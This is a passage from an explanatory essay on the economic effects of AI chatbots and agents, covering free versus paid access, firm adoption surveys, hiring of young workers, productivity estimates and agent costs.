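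The price had not changed for either group, but GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically. This new default increased the use of reasoning more in a week than free access had in half a year. Free users lost automatic switching that December, so the share of them using reasoning may have fallen again.

The spread in use is even wider with agents. According to Friar, agentic work through Codex produces 99.8% of weekly output tokens inside OpenAI, while the ordinary user sends four messages a day. The share of tokens isn't the same as the share of work, since an agent can generate more tokens in an hour than a person reads in a week.

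### The perception gap

Free users and subscribers can form very different ideas of what AI can do, even when both would say they use ChatGPT. Until August 2025, ordinary ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o, while subscribers could pick o3, a far more capable model.

Free and paid access now also differ in kind. A free user in late 2026 types a question to GPT-6 Luna and gets an answer in seconds, while a Pro subscriber can leave an always-on agent to work through a task overnight. A free user who concludes that AI is a handy but unreliable writing aid is fairly describing much of what the free app does.

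There is little evidence on how much this affects people's beliefs. The Decoder's view that many users don't know about the difference was an impression, not a survey finding. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI says the typical power user uses seven times as much computing as the typical user.

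OpenAI sells computing, so it has an interest in persuading people that they use too little. It also doesn't define a power user in that post, and a sevenfold difference in computing needn't mean a sevenfold difference in useful results. Still, the perception gap could slow adoption, because managers and workers decide what to hand over to AI partly based on what they have tried themselves, and most have tried only a free chatbot.

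### What firms report

In early 2026, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at the Banque de France, got this figure from a survey of some 7,000 firms in manufacturing, construction and most services outside finance, wholesale and retail. The share was 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and over 80% among those with 500 or more.

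Only 31% of the firms using generative AI, or about a fifth of all firms surveyed, said they had already seen productivity gains. The 67% counted as users includes firms that were only experimenting, and firms used AI mainly in support functions. This may be why DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, still describes adoption by firms as modest.

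Genre and Parpais conclude that firms' main challenge is now less adopting AI than turning it into lasting improvements in their organization and performance. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. They don't expect their selling prices to fall much, so customers may not see much of the gain.

Euro-area firms are more optimistic about jobs. In a survey of almost 5,000 of them, analyzed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Causation could run either way, because growing firms have more money to spend on new technology. Countries that had invested most in AI also tended to plan the most further investment, so the gap between countries may widen.

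Surveys of workers show the same partial uptake. In Canada, 29% of workers regularly use AI at work, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. American studies put the share at close to half, though they also include less regular users. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in the number of people they employ.

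### Hiring of young people

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how much a language model could speed up or take over their tasks, and compares employment across the groups.

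They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Although the shortfall is large for the people affected, it is small for the economy. The two most exposed groups held about 57% of this age group's jobs, and the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the 11% drop in those jobs amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample.

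Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job, and the decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure.

A separate French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar pattern. It combined official records of hires and departures with the bank's survey of firms' AI use. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact the job requires. The table compares the main numbers, taken from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, with the American ones.

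| Change since November 2022 | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US, people employed, ages 22–25 (to June 2026) | −11% | +10% |
| France, new permanent contracts, ages 21–29 (to March 2026) | −28% | −7.5% |
| France, permanent contracts ended, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |

The French hiring figure, which looks worse than the American one, counts new contracts in a period rather than everyone with a job. Relative to less exposed jobs, hiring fell by 22% and departures by 18%, so the two changes nearly cancel out in total employment. The drop in hiring directly caused some of the drop in departures, because people often leave a job in their first months.

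The study estimates the decline at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. If that figure covers the whole 28% fall, about 20,000 of those hires would have been lost even if exposed occupations had declined only as fast as the least exposed ones. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure. According to Signal49, trade disputes and weak consumer confidence weighed on the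 Canadian economy in 2025.

The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in occupations highly exposed to AI, mostly because unemployed people took longer to find work in them. But it dates the start of the rise to after 2019, so AI can explain at most part of it.

### Whether AI caused the drop

These studies compare occupations, not otherwise identical workers with and without AI. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. For example, they employ more graduates, allow more remote work and did better in the pandemic.

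Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences. Before any adjustment, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's share of college graduates halved the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the true gap could be zero.

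That result has two possible explanations, and the data can't separate them. Graduate hiring may have slumped for reasons unrelated to AI, hurting exposed jobs because they employ so many graduates. Or AI may be affecting graduates in particular, because colleges teach the kind of written, standardized knowledge that language models reproduce well.

The strongest evidence that AI affects employment comes from comparing how people use Claude with job growth across occupations. Anthropic classifies some use as automation, where a person hands over a whole task, and some as complementing the person's own work. For workers aged 22 to 25, each additional standard deviation of automation in an occupation was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth. The link weakened steadily with age. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over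 40. High interest rates or a return to the office wouldn't be expected to produce this pattern.

The gap also kept widening into 2026, well after interest rates peaked. But exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, where the ADP researchers work, notes that others have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. AI probably accounts for part of the American and French declines, but these studies don't show how much.

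### Productivity and consumer benefit

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity are smaller than the excitement about it suggests. In April 2026, Statistics Canada reported that productivity rose at firms that adopted AI, and that the increase accompanied investment in innovation and a broad shift to digital systems. Firms that modernize broadly often add AI too, so AI may be credited with gains from other improvements. Another possibility is that AI raises productivity only at firms that also make these other changes.

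*The challenges posed by AI* (Beau, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Banque de France, cites several forecasts of AI's effect on whole economies. One forecast is that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. After ten years, workers would produce 1% to 2% more than they would have without AI. An annual effect that small would be very hard to detect in a single year's statistics.

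Consumers' gains are easier to find, though official output figures leave out nearly all of them. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson, whose estimate Chatterji and colleagues cite, asked Americans to choose between keeping generative AI and other options, including money. From the answers, they estimated a surplus of at least $97 billion in the United States in 2024, about 0.3% of GDP.

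That is roughly $1,300 per person across the 28% of American adults who used ChatGPT in late 2024, more than five times the yearly price of ChatGPT Plus. People's choices in an experiment may not match what they would pay, but even if the true figure is half as large, free chatbots are worth far more to their users than their contribution to GDP suggests.

### GPT-4's performance as a test case

One can study what free access does by checking which of these effects began after GPT-4o became free in May 2024, and whether the people who produced them were using free models.

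| Effect | Timing | Likely role of free access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages up 5.8-fold in a year | June 2024 to June 2025 | Large |
| Consumer surplus of $97 billion in the US | All of 2024, so partly with the older GPT-3.5 | Large, but not all from GPT-4's level |
| Productivity gains at 31% of French firms using AI | Reported in spring 2026 | Unclear |
| Young people's hiring gap | Opened after 2022 and widened steadily | Probably small |

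The link between access and economic effects is clearest in consumer use. The great majority of ChatGPT's users are free users, and the number of messages grew almost sixfold in the year after free users got GPT-4o. But other changes happened at the same time. OpenAI added web search and image creation, and use spread fastest in low- and middle-income countries.

The link to jobs is much weaker, partly because of timing. The hiring gap opened after 2022, well over a year before GPT-4o became free. By July 2025 it had reached 15%, having widened by about half a percentage point a month since ChatGPT's launch. Over the next 11 months it widened by 4 points, which is slightly slower, even though free users got GPT-5. Two readings can't establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that better free models sped up the effect.

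Cost is a second reason for doubt. At GPT-4's 2023 launch price, a reply to a customer that used 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens cost 5.4 cents. Two hundred such replies a day would have cost about $11, less than an American support worker earns in an hour. An employer who wanted GPT-4 to answer customers in 2023 would have worried far more about wrong answers, privacy and connecting it to the company's systems than about the price.

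Free access may have affected work in a less visible way. In June 2025, people sent 716 million work messages a day from consumer accounts, most of which were presumably free. Someone who drafts emails with a personal account may finish earlier, or write better emails, without the employer knowing. This would not appear as adoption in surveys of firms, and it would affect productivity figures only if the person then did more work.

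A proper test would compare similar people who got free access at different times. That would be difficult with GPT-4o, because OpenAI opened it to free users across most of the world within weeks.

### How fast organizations can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think organizations determine how quickly AI has economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and firms, each of which has its own speed limit. Companies must rearrange jobs, train staff, satisfy regulators and learn where a system fails, which can take decades in high-stakes fields such as medicine. A sudden jump in model quality doesn't shorten those steps much.

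Their main historical example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a study of electric motors by the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, and they saved relatively little. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often on a single floor.

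In 1899, electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners had good reason to wait, since their old factories still worked. David also notes that utilities cut the real price of electricity substantially during the 1910s, so cheaper supply played a role in this example alongside the reorganization of factories.

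People who expect faster effects point out that ChatGPT reached a tenth of the world's adults in under three years. In one American survey, 40% of adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison is unfair because a computer was expensive and its buyer meant to use it, while anyone can try a free chatbot once. In the American survey, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

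The argument about agents is harder to answer with history. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but an agent can open the same files and use the same programs as the person whose task it takes over, so a firm might get much of the benefit without redesigning anything. Someone still has to give the agent access, check its work and answer for its mistakes, which also changes how people work, though perhaps by less.

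If reorganization is the bottleneck, gains should appear mainly in firms that also invest in other changes, as Statistics Canada found, and most firms that adopt AI should report little gain, as in the French survey. If agents remove the bottleneck, firms that change nothing else should also gain within months of a capable model's release. Customer support, whose share of AI spending at Ramp's customers jumped between June and October, could be an early example. But this spending shows only that firms are trying AI in support, and support has long been one of the easiest jobs to separate from the rest of a company.

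The hiring of young people is consistent with either view. A firm that expects AI to do junior work can leave a vacancy unfilled without reorganizing anything, so hiring could fall years before output rises.

The evidence so far favors Narayanan and Kapoor's view of firms, but most of it covers chatbots. Firms have had agents that can do long tasks for only about a year, and the American payroll data end in June 2026, before the summer's price cuts.

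### Where cost still matters

Price matters most for individuals who want agents. The long agent session priced earlier costs 27 cents on GPT-6 Luna, three times as much as a month of chat for a free user. If each of ChatGPT's 950 million free users ran one such session a week, the sessions would cost about $1.1 billion a month at list prices, compared with $86 million for chat. On GPT-6.1 Sol, they would cost about $14 billion a month.

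If an office worker ran one session every working day, the employer would pay about $68 a month for GPT-6.1 Sol or $272 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 1.4% or 5.4% of a $5,000 monthly salary. Heavy use can strain a budget, as it did at Uber, but at one session a day, the time staff spend checking an agent's work probably costs a firm more than the tokens do.
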